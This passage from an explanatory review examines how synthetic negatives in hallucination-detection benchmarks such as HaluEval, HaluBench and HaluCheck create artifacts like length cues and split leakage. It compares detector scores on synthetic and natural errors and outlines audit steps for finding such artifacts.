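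The filtering step may also have made the labels worse. It was meant to keep the more convincing of two wrong answers, but ChatGPT was prompted to select the "best and correct answer", so it would tend to choose a candidate that happened to be right. Suppose 5% of candidates are accidentally right, independently of each other, and ChatGPT always prefers a right answer to a wrong one. Then 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the selected "wrong" answers would be right. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the generated examples still need quality control.

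### Changing as little as possible

A stronger model can make a smaller edit. In *Lynx*, Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o this way to build a test set called HaluBench. They started from four question-answering datasets: DROP (reading comprehension, often with arithmetic), FinanceBench (company accounts), COVID-QA and PubMedQA (medical research). They gave GPT-4o the question, the correct answer and the evidence, and asked it to change the answer subtly so that it was wrong but still looked valid, and to state what it had changed.

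In one DROP passage about an American football game, the Chiefs kicked a 42-yard field goal and the Rams a 41-yard one. The question is which team kicked the longest field goal, and the correct answer, "Chiefs", is changed to "Rams". The edit leaves no trace in the response, so a detector has to read the passage and compare the distances.

Other edits are easier to recognise. A FinanceBench question asks for PepsiCo's fixed asset turnover, which is revenue divided by the value of property and equipment. The answer in HaluBench is "3.7%", but the question asks for a plain ratio, so the percent sign alone is suspicious. An edited PubMedQA answer begins with "No" and denies that blood pressure in childhood predicts hypertension in adults. The edit apparently reversed a positive finding by adding negations, so the word "not" can remain a cue even when a strong model makes the edits.

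For each of the four datasets, the team combined 500 original answers with edited answers to 500 other questions. These 4,000 examples make up about a quarter of HaluBench. Another 10,000 or so come from HaluEval and 900 from RAGTruth, and only 160 of the RAGTruth responses contain errors. An overall HaluBench score is therefore a very weak measure of how well a detector catches natural errors.

### When the two classes have different authors

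In HaluEval's question-answering set, the supported answers come from HotpotQA, and ChatGPT wrote the unsupported ones. A detector trained on such data could therefore learn to recognise the length, phrasing or fluency of ChatGPT's answers instead of checking whether the passage supports them.

There is some evidence of this in HaluEval. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of hallucination detectors, reports that HaluEval's hallucinated answers tend to be longer. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval with a simple comparison of word use, but their method needed the correct answer as an input, which a real detector wouldn't have.

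Using the same author for both classes doesn't necessarily solve the problem. PHANTOM is a test set of questions about US company filings, and Llama-3.3-70B wrote both its supported and its unsupported answers. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, measured the lengths of 15,443 pairs:

| Words per answer | Shortest | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
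| Unsupported | 28 | 55 | 67 | 88 | 76.5 |
| Supported | 1 | 2 | 25 | 55 | 35.0 |

These figures are enough to build a crude detector that never looks at the source. Flagging every answer of 55 words or more would catch about 75% of the unsupported answers and wrongly flag about 25% of the supported ones, for a balanced accuracy of roughly 75%. Half of the supported answers are shorter than the shortest unsupported one, so a detector could use length to mark all of these as supported without making a mistake. The lengths probably differ because a correct answer can be a brief extract from the filing, while a model that has to invent a convincing error tends to elaborate.

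Length is only partly an artifact, though. *The Illusion of Progress* also examined ordinary answers from a Llama and a Mistral model to three sets of factual questions. Using only the length of a single answer to predict whether it was wrong gave an average AUROC of 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral. The answers were labeled for correctness rather than support, but the results suggest that a detector that flags long answers would catch some natural errors too.

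Differences in authors' styles also don't help every detector. Without a passage, ChatGPT labelled only 62.6% of HaluEval's question-answering examples correctly, even though it had written the wrong answers itself. A judge that rates fluent full sentences as more reliable than short fragments could even do worse because of these differences. Minimal edits reduce the problem because they keep most of the original wording, but the edited words still come from the generator.

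### Edits that leave the response supported

A recipe for making synthetic negatives assigns the label before anyone has checked whether the edit worked. Chen, Zhu and Wang asked a model to produce nine kinds of error in answers about company filings. A separate verification step confirmed the intended error in 66.3% to 100% of cases, depending on the kind of error. They dropped the cases that failed, but anyone who builds a dataset without verification will keep them.

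Human annotators checked 200 HaluBench examples, 50 from each of four datasets, and agreed with the labels 94% of the time. Agreement ranged from 90% on FinanceBench to 96% on the two medical datasets, with about 13 disagreements in total. The error rate may be higher among the edited answers. If half the examples had edited answers and all the disagreements were about those, 13% of the edits would have failed.

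One of the hallucination examples that Ravi and colleagues print seems to be supported by its passage. According to the passage, the US Centers for Disease Control developed an rRT-PCR test to diagnose COVID-19, and "rRT-PCR test" is the answer given to a question about what kind of test can diagnose the disease. This may just be a supported example with the wrong caption.

Some of HaluEval's labels are doubtful for a different reason. An answer that is too general, or that answers a different question, can still agree with the passage. Ravi and colleagues count an incorrect answer as faithful if it is consistent with the source, yet they included HaluEval's question-answering examples in HaluBench. By their definition, some of the examples labeled as hallucinations might be faithful.

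Failed edits cause label errors, which can make a detector that relies on a shortcut look better than one that checks support. Suppose 5% of the responses labelled "unsupported" in a test are really supported. A detector that checks support perfectly will pass them and so have a recall of 0.95, while a detector that recognises the generator's style can reach 1.00.

### Versions of one example in training and test

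A synthetic negative usually has a nearly identical supported version in the dataset, and often several other variants made from the same sentence. FactCC's program, for example, can make a paraphrase and several wrong versions from one sentence. If the dataset's builder then splits the examples at random, "Snow was predicted" may end up in the training set and "Snow wasn't predicted" in the test set. A detector could reject the second sentence because it differs from the memorized first one, without using the article.

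PHANTOM carries a similar risk. It places the passage relevant to each question at the beginning, middle or end of contexts of different lengths, so the same question and its answers can occur in many rows. A random split of the rows would put copies on both sides. To avoid this, a builder has to split by original source or question, keeping everything made from it together.

### The case for synthetic data

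Qiu and colleagues give the best recent defence of synthetic negatives. Their dataset, HaluCheck, has nearly 43,000 pairs in English and Chinese. One part contains Wikipedia-style passages and answers with altered facts. The other contains records of AI agents using tools, with an error inserted at one step. For example, an agent reads the ID 5 in a tool's output and reports it as 8.

Because the builders know where each error is, they can test whether a detector finds the right words. This helps expose shortcuts, since a detector that relies on length or style may guess the label but can't locate the error. On the English passages, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best accuracy, 84.9%, and an F1 of 73.0% for locating errors. Llama-3.3-70B had an accuracy of 63.5% but an F1 of 25.3% for locating errors.

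Builders can also generate new examples at any time, which reduces the risk of testing a model on public examples it was trained on. But examples made with the same recipe carry the same traces, so a detector that has learned to spot those traces will do just as well on the new examples.

Qiu and colleagues took several precautions against artifacts. They had three models from different families write the errors, and they kept an example only if all three gave it a high enough quality score. The smaller test set never includes both members of a pair. They also compared perplexity, which is lower for text that a language model can predict more easily. The averages for altered and original texts were almost the same in Chinese (16.74 and 16.67) but further apart in English (12.14 and 11.05). The team concluded that the edits left no visibly unnatural artifacts. But perplexity is an average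 per word, so similar values wouldn't rule out a difference in length like PHANTOM's.

The labels were still not always exact. The researchers inspected 100 examples from each part and judged about 98% of the edits to passages valid, but only 92% of the edits to English agent records and 84% of the edits to Chinese ones.

Across 14 models, accuracy on HaluCheck's altered passages correlated strongly with accuracy on natural errors, at 0.95 in English and 0.87 in Chinese. For the English agent records, the correlation in accuracy was only 0.17, too low to distinguish from chance with so few models, although recall correlated at 0.87. This weakens the case for using synthetic negatives in grounding tests in particular, because the agent records test agreement with a given context, while the passages come without a source and mainly test knowledge of the world. Even a strong correlation only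 shows that models that do better on one test tend to do better on the other, and their scores on natural errors could still be much lower.

### Four reasons for a flattering score

A detector can score higher on synthetic negatives than it would on natural errors because of artifacts, missing error types, errors that are too blatant, or the use of the same recipe to make negatives for training and test. Only artifacts lead to shortcut learning. A shared recipe can make shortcut learning worse, because the detector can learn from the training set the same cues that appear in the test. When the problem is missing error types or blatant errors, the detector may be checking the source properly and still do worse in real use.

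Artifacts are cues such as Bordeaux appearing as a football coach, or the length of PHANTOM's unsupported answers. Removing such a cue should lower the score of a detector that depends on it, even if the errors stay the same.

Synthetic negatives can also fail to cover some types of error. In the earlier library example, a program that swaps dates can make the library reopen in 1962, but it can't add a new children's room. Kryściński and colleagues found that most of FactCC's mistakes involved common-sense errors by the summarisation models, which are easy for people to notice but hard to turn into rules. Cao and colleagues trained a model to correct errors. It restored 62% of their artificially altered summaries but corrected only 11 of 62 natural errors (18%), which they blamed on the limited range of errors in the training data. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*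 (2025) argues that hallucinations written on instruction inevitably differ from those in real use. This seems plausible for the overall mix of errors but too strong for every individual error, since a model could easily write "Rams" for "Chiefs" by accident.

Blatancy is hard to measure because the size of an edit doesn't reliably predict how difficult it is to detect. Qiu and colleagues graded the altered facts in HaluCheck as obvious, moderate or subtle, and models on average recognised 87.5%, 76.7% and 81.6% of them respectively, so the moderate errors were the hardest. One "subtle" passage about a popular song has five small changes and an invented magazine citation, which give a detector six chances to notice that something is wrong. Chen, Zhu and Wang found that an LLM judge missed more errors when the answer departed further from the correct one.

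Training a detector on negatives made with one recipe can improve its results on tests that share the recipe and worsen them on some others. Ravi and colleagues trained their detector, Lynx, partly on answers that GPT-4o had edited in the same way as those in HaluBench. Compared with the model it was built from, the larger version of Lynx gained 8 to 17 points of accuracy on the four edited datasets and lost 3.6 on RAGTruth. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on HaluCheck. The models improved on its test set and on Chinese text from elsewhere, but got worse on outside tests with English text and agent records. The outside English test also used synthetic negatives, so what the models learned from one recipe did not carry over to another.

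Detectors trained on one generator's errors can also work on another's. *HalluPeer* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of false statements in scientific peer reviews, trained detectors on errors inserted by one model and tested them on errors inserted by two others. Detection F1 changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. This is evidence that the detectors didn't rely on one generator's style, but they may still have relied on the recipe, because the instructions and types of error stayed the same. In a further test on real reviews, one of the detectors caught all 20 natural errors that people had found, with a false positive rate of 22.1%, so it had learned something that applied beyond the recipe.

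## Scores on synthetic negatives compared with scores on real errors

The ideal way to measure how much synthetic negatives inflate a detector's score is to run the detector on two tests that differ only in where the errors came from. The tests would have the same sources, supported responses, annotators and proportion of errors. Most published comparisons change several of these at once. Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue in *Mycelium*, a review of hallucination tests and detectors, that a score reflects both the detector and the test. Scores from different tests are comparable only if the tests define, label and measure errors in similar ways.

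### Edited summaries and real ones

In an early comparison on news summaries, Goyal and Durrett trained detectors on synthetic negatives, then tested them on held-out negatives generated the same way and on model-written summaries that people had labelled. They did this for two datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. The reference summaries in CNN/DailyMail have several sentences and stay close to the article's wording. XSum uses the first sentence of a BBC article as the summary of the rest, and that sentence often draws on several parts of the article or adds something new.

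Goyal and Durrett created synthetic negatives in two ways. One used FactCC's rules, which make edits such as swapping names, numbers and pronouns. The other used a model that produces ranked paraphrases of a reference summary. They took the tenth-best paraphrase, assuming that a low-ranked one was more likely to contain a mistake.

The detectors also differed in design. One judged the summary as a whole. Another judged each grammatical link between two words, such as a verb and its subject, and rejected the summary if any link was unsupported. The table gives their balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%.

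| Recipe | Detector | CNN/DailyMail, synthetic | CNN/DailyMail, natural | XSum, synthetic | XSum, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Whole summary | 96.4% | 72.3% | 96.1% | 50.9% |
| Rules | Word links | 95.4% | 76.7% | 94.3% | 51.2% |
| Paraphrases | Whole summary | 91.2% | 64.4% | 97.9% | 54.2% |
| Paraphrases | Word links | 97.3% | 72.1% | 97.1% | 53.0% |

Neither prevalence nor chance can explain these drops in balanced accuracy, although the natural scores for CNN/DailyMail are imprecise. About 14% of the model-written summaries in the matching validation set contained errors. If the rate was similar among the 503 test summaries, about 70 of them had errors, which gives each score a standard error of roughly 3 points. That is too large to rank the detectors reliably, but much smaller than a drop of 24 points.

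The synthetic scores were also a poor guide to which version of a model to keep. During training on the CNN/DailyMail data, accuracy on held-out synthetic negatives rose steadily, while accuracy on natural errors jumped up and down. Goyal and Durrett used human-labelled validation summaries to choose the version of each model. A developer with only synthetic data could not have done this, and might have ended up with a worse detector than the ones in the table.

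### Why the summary detectors failed

Goyal and Durrett also sorted samples of natural and synthetic errors by type. In XSum, 60% of the errors made by BART, a summarisation model, came from adding something that wasn't in the article. In CNN/DailyMail, most errors came from shortening or merging sentences, which mixed up who did what or where. In one summary, two boys from Delaware were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were actually in hospital after a trip there. Almost all the errors about events that FactCC's rules produced came from swapping pronouns. These categories are somewhat subjective, since Goyal and Durrett agreed on what counted as an error only 74% of the time.

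Missing error types are therefore a likely cause of the drop. For XSum, wrong labels may be another. Both recipes start from reference summaries and label them as supported, but most of XSum's reference summaries contain something that the article doesn't support. These labels would have trained the detectors to accept such additions. The held-out synthetic test had the same wrong labels, so it would have counted accepting them as correct, while the human annotators marked them as errors. For this reason alone, a detector could score 96% on the synthetic test and 51% on the human-annotated one, without using any artifact.

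Training on natural errors, using 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries, raised balanced accuracy on natural XSum errors to 65.6% for the whole-summary detector and 78.7% for the word-link detector. Both had scored near 51% when trained on about 50,000 rule-based examples. Some of this gain may come from learning how these annotators applied the label, since the training and test summaries came from the same annotation project.

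Detectors trained on XSum's natural errors also did poorly on CNN/DailyMail, where the best of them scored only 55.9%. That is about 23 points below the best score on XSum, and the drop between synthetic and natural errors within CNN/DailyMail was similar. A large drop between two tests can therefore occur even when all the errors in both are natural.

The detector's accuracy seems to have depended much less on which model wrote the summaries than on what kind of summaries they were. In another experiment on XSum, Goyal and Durrett left one model's summaries out of the training data and tested the detector on summaries from that model. Accuracy stayed within three points of its level when the training data included that model's summaries, and was sometimes higher.

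### One synthetic test and two natural ones

Chen and colleagues compared several detectors on question answering, using HaluEval as the synthetic test. For natural errors, they used the question-answering part of RAGTruth and their new dataset, Trivia+, which contains 3,224 human-labelled answers from three language models.

Their results include three quite different kinds of detector:

- a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, fine-tuned on labelled examples
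- an LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a carefully written prompt and no examples
- SelfCheckGPT, using three samples, also from Claude 3.5 Sonnet

F1 fell for all three detectors, but prevalence also fell, from 50% in HaluEval to about 18% in the RAGTruth test set and 35% in Trivia+. To separate the two effects, the fourth column of the table shows the F1 each detector would have at the new prevalence if its error rates were the same as on HaluEval. This is the same calculation made earlier for the judge. The balanced accuracies are also calculated, but the other F1 scores and the AUROCs are as published.

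| Detector | Test | F1 | F1 if only prevalence had changed | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | HaluEval | 0.996 | | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned | RAGTruth | 0.671 | above 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.871 |
| Fine-tuned | Trivia+ | 0.663 | above 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.777 |
| LLM judge | HaluEval | 0.825 | | 0.82 | 0.815 |
| LLM judge | RAGTruth | 0.617 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.825 |
| LLM judge | Trivia+ | 0.694 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.766 |
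| SelfCheckGPT | HaluEval | 0.869 | | 0.87 | 0.906 |
| SelfCheckGPT | RAGTruth | 0.346 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.586 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Trivia+ | 0.675 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.795 |

For the fine-tuned detector and SelfCheckGPT, Chen and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the test set. This somewhat inflates both detectors' F1 scores and also affects their balanced accuracy. AUROC, which needs no threshold, shows the same pattern.

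The earlier calculation showed that prevalence explains the judge's whole drop on RAGTruth. It explains only a little over half of the drop on Trivia+, where the judge also caught fewer errors (82% instead of 87%) and wrongly flagged more supported answers (29% instead of 24%). Chen and colleagues conclude that errors written on request are easier to detect and make tests deceptive. For this judge, only the comparison with Trivia+ supports that conclusion, with a difference of about five points in balanced accuracy.

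By contrast, prevalence explains almost none of the fine-tuned detector's drop. Its balanced accuracy was 19 points lower on RAGTruth and 26 points lower on Trivia+.

### Did the fine-tuned detector learn artifacts?

The fine-tuned scores come from separate detectors, each trained and tested on a single dataset. They show that a model can learn to separate HaluEval's two classes almost perfectly, and that the same training method does much worse on natural errors. They don't show how well a detector trained on HaluEval would detect natural errors.

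Artifacts in HaluEval are the obvious explanation. The judge had no training on HaluEval and did about as well on its errors as on RAGTruth's. A model that did train on HaluEval made almost no mistakes, so it must have learned something from the training data that the judge did not use. Different writers produced HaluEval's right and wrong answers, which would give the model many differences to learn.

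Other differences between the datasets could have contributed:

- **Training data.** HaluEval's question-answering set has 20,000 examples, about six times as many as Trivia+.
- **Wrong labels.** If 10% of the labels in each class of a test were wrong, a detector that made no mistakes would still have a balanced accuracy of only 90%. Human labels for long answers and long sources are hard to get right.
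- **Source length.** The median source has 321 characters in HaluEval and about 2,800 in Trivia+, where some are far longer.

Source length can explain only part of the gap. The fine-tuned detector's F1 was 0.504 on Trivia+ answers with sources over 5,000 characters and 0.725 on those with sources under 1,000 characters, which are about as long as HaluEval's. Even the higher score is far below the 0.996 on HaluEval.

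Chen and colleagues also plotted an entailment model's embeddings of the examples. HaluEval's wrong answers formed clusters away from the right ones, while natural errors were mixed in with supported answers. This fits the artifact explanation but isn't independent proof of it. The groups might also separate because HaluEval's wrong answers contradict their sources more plainly.

A large drop in score isn't enough to show that a detector learned artifacts of the synthetic data. SelfCheckGPT wasn't trained on HaluEval, yet its AUROC fell from 0.906 there to 0.586 on RAGTruth. At the chosen threshold, it flagged 73% of RAGTruth's supported answers, compared with 12% of HaluEval's. Its F1 on RAGTruth was 0.346, only slightly better than the 0.30 from flagging every answer.

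The likely reason is that the two tests use different kinds of answer. Many HaluEval questions have one short correct answer, so repeated samples will often agree on it, and a wrong answer will contradict them. RAGTruth's answers are longer responses to web searches, and two good responses can include different details from the same passages. SelfCheckGPT would then measure little agreement even when the source supports everything in the answer.

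### Two synthetic tests can disagree as well

A detector's scores can also differ greatly between synthetic tests. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested a detector that compares embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning. Its false positive rate was 0% on a test where the wrong answers were taken from other questions. On HaluEval the rate was 100%, meaning that at the chosen threshold the detector flagged every correct answer as wrong.

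The paper treats HaluEval's errors as real hallucinations, but ChatGPT wrote them on instruction, so both sets are synthetic. The other set uses answers to different questions, which are usually off topic and therefore easy to detect with embeddings, while HaluEval's wrong answers stay on topic.

HaluEval was therefore nearly trivial for Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned model, moderately hard for their judge and impossible for this detector. How hard a set of negatives is depends on the kind of detector.

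Scores on natural errors can also be inflated if a language model supplies the labels. Chen and colleagues rescored detectors on Trivia+ using labels from an LLM instead of the human ones. F1 for a judge with three examples in its prompt rose from 0.692 to 0.929, although its answers hadn't changed. The judge presumably made many of the same mistakes as the labeling model, which then counted as correct.

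### Accuracy when most responses are supported

Ravi and colleagues report the accuracy of Lynx and other detectors on each part of HaluBench. The four middle columns of the table cover answers that GPT-4o edited, and only the RAGTruth column covers natural errors. They trained the larger Lynx from Llama-3-70B. The last row shows the score of a detector that calls every response supported.

| Detector | HaluEval | FinanceBench | DROP | COVID-QA | PubMedQA | RAGTruth |
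|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 85.3% | 84.3% | 95.0% | 82.1% | 84.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.0% | 72.7% | 69.4% | 85.0% | 82.6% | 83.8% |
| Lynx (70B) | 88.4% | 81.4% | 86.4% | 97.5% | 90.4% | 80.2% |
| Lynx recipe plus RAGTruth data | 88.8% | 81.2% | 85.3% | 96.9% | 88.8% | 85.8% |
| Always "supported" | about 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 82.2% |

In RAGTruth, where the errors are natural, only 160 of the 900 responses contain errors, so a detector that never flags anything is right 82.2% of the time. GPT-4o is right 84.3% of the time, only two points more, and Lynx is right less often than a detector that flags nothing. GPT-4o scores about the same on most of the synthetic errors, but this doesn't show that it detects natural errors equally well.

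Scoring below the empty detector doesn't make these detectors useless, because on a set like this the same accuracy can correspond to very different balanced accuracies. GPT-4o got about 141 of the 900 responses wrong. Its balanced accuracy was 56% if all 141 were missed errors and 90% if all were false alarms. Chen and colleagues' judge was right on 80.6% of what appear to be the same 900 responses, which is also below the empty detector, but its balanced accuracy was about 83%. HaluBench's accuracy figures therefore can't show whether natural errors are harder to detect.

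The same problem makes Lynx's loss of 3.6 points on RAGTruth, or about 32 responses, hard to interpret. Lynx may have become worse at recognising natural errors. Or it may have learned to flag responses more often because about half of its training examples were unsupported, which lowers accuracy when 82% of responses are supported.

Ravi and colleagues then trained another version with 2,000 additional RAGTruth examples. Its accuracy on RAGTruth was 85.8%, and it lost at most 1.6 points on the edited sets. The extra data may have taught the model what natural errors look like, or only that most responses in RAGTruth are supported. Recall and the false positive rate would have helped distinguish these explanations.

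### Newer models checking image captions

The judges discussed so far date from 2024. The most controlled comparison using newer judges comes from a related task, in which the source is an image. For *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro describe 1,000 images in captions that averaged over 200 words. Annotators corrected the factual mistakes, which produced a set of natural errors and a set of clean captions. Gemini 3 Flash then inserted errors into the clean captions, so the tests on natural and synthetic errors use the same images and nearly the same text.

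The team also tried to remove the easiest synthetic errors. Over two rounds, GPT-5.2 read each altered caption without the image, and the team dropped any inserted error the model found.

Models then had to mark which words of a caption were wrong. The first two columns show F1 over individual words or word pieces, and the last two show recall.

| Model | F1, natural | F1, synthetic | Recall, natural | Recall, synthetic |
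|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The models in the table found synthetic errors far more easily than real ones, except for Claude Opus 4.6, which did badly on both tests. A difference in how many errors the captions contained could affect F1, but it wouldn't by itself explain the drop in recall. The averages may still exaggerate the gap, depending on how the scoring treats the original captions that had no errors, which were about 37% of the total.

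The gap remains when errors of the same type are compared, so a different mix of error types doesn't explain it either. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 73% of inserted colour errors but 11% of natural ones. For errors in text that appeared in the image, it found 87% of inserted ones and 37% of natural ones, and for errors about where things were, 62% and 13%.

Learned artifacts are also an unlikely explanation, because these models were not trained on the inserted errors and the filter had removed many textual clues. It seems more likely that the natural errors were harder to see. Models writing captions tend to make mistakes where an image is hard to read or differs from what is usual, and models checking those captions are likely to have trouble in the same places. In one example, a caption mentioned a Safari icon that was not in the dock of a Mac screen. Most models missed the error, probably because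 the icon is usually there. An inserted error can fall anywhere, including on an obvious detail such as the color of a large red car.

Something similar could happen with text if models misread the same complicated sentence both when writing an answer and when checking it. The effect may be smaller, because a short passage is usually easier for a model to read than a crowded image. These figures therefore shouldn't be used to estimate the gap for grounding detectors.

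### Rankings are more stable than scores

Wang and colleagues also found that models ranked similarly on the two tests, with a rank correlation of 0.86 for F1 and 0.95 for recall. This agrees with Qiu and colleagues' results for altered passages, but not for English agent records. A synthetic test may therefore be good enough for choosing between models, even when its scores are several times too high.

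There are two reasons to be careful with this correlation. The models ranged from some that found almost nothing to the best available at the time, and such a wide range is easier to rank than a few close competitors. They were also all general-purpose models given the same prompt, whereas in Chen and colleagues' results, the ranking changed between benchmarks when one detector had trained on examples made with the recipe. The fine-tuned model's F1 was 0.17 higher than the judge's on HaluEval but 0.03 lower on Trivia+.

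Comparisons that use real errors from the newest models are likely to stay scarce, partly because those models make fewer errors. *OptArgus* (2026) tests detectors on both inserted and natural errors in a different field, where language models turn written problems into mathematical optimisation models. It leaves GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro out of the natural test because they would have produced too few errors to study on the 484 problems used. Natural errors in such tests therefore come mostly from weaker models, and a detector's score on them may not apply to the errors of stronger ones.

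### Evidence that synthetic training can transfer

Some detectors trained only on synthetic errors also work on real ones. *HalluGen* (2025) tested one on image restoration, where software reconstructs an image from a degraded measurement and sometimes invents details. The detector's AUROC was 0.91 on synthetic errors that conflicted with the measurement, 0.77 on synthetic errors that were consistent with it, and 0.73 on the output of real restoration software. The score on real output was therefore 0.18 lower than on the first type of synthetic error but only 0.04 lower than on the second, so the gap depends heavily on which types of error the synthetic test includes.

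The best evidence from text comes from *HalluPeer*, where a detector caught all 20 natural errors in a test on 1,161 real peer reviews, with a false positive rate of 22.1%. Twenty errors are too few to estimate recall precisely. A detector with a true recall of 83% would still catch all 20 about once in 40 attempts, so the 95% confidence interval for recall extends down to roughly 83%. Balanced accuracy was about 89%, but it would be about 80% if recall were 83%.

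A version of the same model trained and tested on synthetic errors had a review-level accuracy of 90%, so accuracy was little or no lower on real reviews. But the balance between missed errors and false positives was different. On the synthetic test, recall was 85% and the false positive rate, estimated from the published precision, was about 4%. On real reviews, recall was higher and the false positive rate was about five times as high. The comparison is rough because the two versions were trained on reviews from different conferences, but it suggests that the detector wrongly flags ordinary reviews much more often than the ones in its synthetic test.

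Part of the reason may be that the dataset includes only reviews whose main points agreed with the final assessment of the paper, while real reviews are more varied. The detector also sometimes flagged a reviewer for repeating an exaggerated claim from the paper itself.

With a false alarm rate of 22.1%, the detector would wrongly flag about 250 of the 1,141 reviews without a known error. Because known errors are so rare, only about 7% of its flags would be correct.

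HalluPeer also found that trained detectors did much better than general-purpose judges on its synthetic test. GPT-5.2 classified 58% of reviews correctly, while a fine-tuned model with only 3 billion parameters classified 84% correctly. A similar gap on HaluEval suggested that the trained model may have learned to recognize how the synthetic errors were generated. In HalluPeer, however, the trained detector also found more of the errors in real reviews than the untrained models did, which suggests that it learned at least some skill that applies to real errors.

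The 20 real errors are also better evidence than the detectors' stable scores across generators, because no recipe produced them. But they came from human reviewers, so HalluPeer's result doesn't show how well the detector would find the mistakes a language model makes when writing a review.

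## Checking a test set for artifacts

A builder who has only synthetic negatives can't measure the gap to natural errors, but can still look for artifacts before running any detector. The six checks below are ordered roughly from quickest to most laborious. They need the test set, its training set if it has one, and, for one check, extra text from the generator. They can show which cues are available to a detector, but not whether it uses them.

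Two precautions apply to all six steps. If a test set combines several datasets, each needs its own audit, because pooling can hide a cue. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026), a paper on small hallucination detectors, reports that answer length alone has an AUROC of 0.970 on the 10,000 HaluEval answers in HaluBench but only 0.720 on all 14,900 answers in the benchmark. Any classifier in the audit also needs cross-validation, which means training it on, say, four fifths of the examples, testing it on the rest, and repeating with a different fifth held out until every example has been tested. All versions of one example should stay in the same fifth (see step 6).

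### Step 1: length

One check is to use each response's word count as a detector's suspicion score and calculate the AUROC. A value far below 0.5 is as worrying as one far above it, since a detector can just as easily learn that short responses are unsupported.

In *ChainPoll*, Friel and Sanyal (2023) rejected HaluEval for their benchmark partly because its supported and unsupported answers differed in length. In its question-answering set, unsupported answers averaged 66 characters and supported ones 14. About 90% of supported answers had fewer than 25 characters, compared with 5% of unsupported ones. Flagging every answer of 25 characters or more would therefore give a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of about 10%, for a balanced accuracy of about 92.5%.

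Length can also predict natural errors, partly because a longer response has more places to go wrong. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that, for one model in RAGTruth, the share of responses with errors rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. It is therefore more useful to compare length's AUROC on a synthetic test set with its AUROC on natural errors from a similar task than with 0.5. *FlashAttention with Statistics* reports that length has an AUROC of 0.702 on RAGTruth's question-answering part and 0.574 on Trivia+. Compared with those figures, 0.65 on a synthetic test set would be unremarkable, but 0.970 is much too high.

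A length result close to 0.5 rules out few artifacts. The two classes could have the same average length and still differ in wording, or one class could contain both the shortest and longest responses.

### Step 2: words and punctuation

One way to check for artifacts is to count how many responses in each class contain each word and punctuation mark, then apply the z-test from research on natural language inference. The count should include punctuation because a percent sign or a final full stop can reveal the label as easily as a word.

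*CKBP v2* (2023), which presents a test set for commonsense knowledge, provides workable settings for an artifact audit. Its audit tested 3,852 words, ignored any that occurred fewer than 20 times, and used a significance level of 0.01 with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of words tested. The resulting z threshold is about 4.6. The audit found 83 words above it, and the paper concluded that they were too infrequent to matter much.

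A cue is worrying if it is both frequent and strongly skewed toward one class, particularly if the recipe explains it. Suppose "not" appears in 30% of the unsupported responses and 5% of the supported ones. Flagging every response that contains it would give a balanced accuracy of 62.5%, which is high for a single word. It helps to list the 20 or so strongest words for each class and read some of the responses they appear in, because the z value doesn't show whether a word comes from the recipe, the topic or a real tendency of models to make mistakes.

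The test is weak on small datasets. In a balanced set, a word that occurs in 20 responses has a z of only 4.5 even if all 20 are unsupported, so it can't pass the threshold. One remedy is to choose a few groups of words in advance, such as all negations or all hedging words, and test each group as if it were one word. The test can also overstate the evidence when many responses share a source. For example, a footballer's name might occur in ten responses about the same match. Those responses aren't independent evidence, so it is safer to count each source once.

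### Step 3: a classifier that sees only the response

Single-word counts miss cues that depend on combinations of words. A classifier trained on whole responses, without the question or source, can find some of these cues. A common choice is TF-IDF with logistic regression. TF-IDF represents a response by its words, with more weight on words rare in the dataset, and logistic regression learns how strongly each word predicts the label.

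*FlashAttention with Statistics* applies this method, with single words and word pairs, to four test sets. The table shows AUROC.

| Input | RAGTruth questions | Trivia+ | HaluBench, filtered | HaluBench, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 0.702 | 0.574 | 0.580 | 0.727 |
| TF-IDF of the response | 0.726 | 0.658 | 0.663 | 0.842 |

The errors in RAGTruth and Trivia+ are natural, but a classifier can still predict them moderately well without seeing the source. Errors in the unfiltered version of HaluBench are notably easier to predict this way, so the paper calls it too easy a test.

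These baselines also help in interpreting detector scores. On HaluBench and Trivia+, a detector that used a set of attention features called A7 scored within 0.04 of the TF-IDF classifier. Detectors that used the A64 set or the model's hidden states beat TF-IDF by more than 0.1. The A7 detector's scores alone are therefore weak evidence that it checks responses against the source.

As with the hypothesis-only classifiers, a high score may partly reflect knowledge of the world, and a low score doesn't rule out artifacts. TF-IDF ignores most word order, so if the score is low, the builder should repeat the check with a stronger model.

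### A worked example

Suppose a test set has 500 supported and 500 unsupported responses. The numbers here are invented. A response-only classifier gets 390 of each class right, for a balanced accuracy of 78%. A detector that also reads the source gets 450 of each class right, for a balanced accuracy of 90%.

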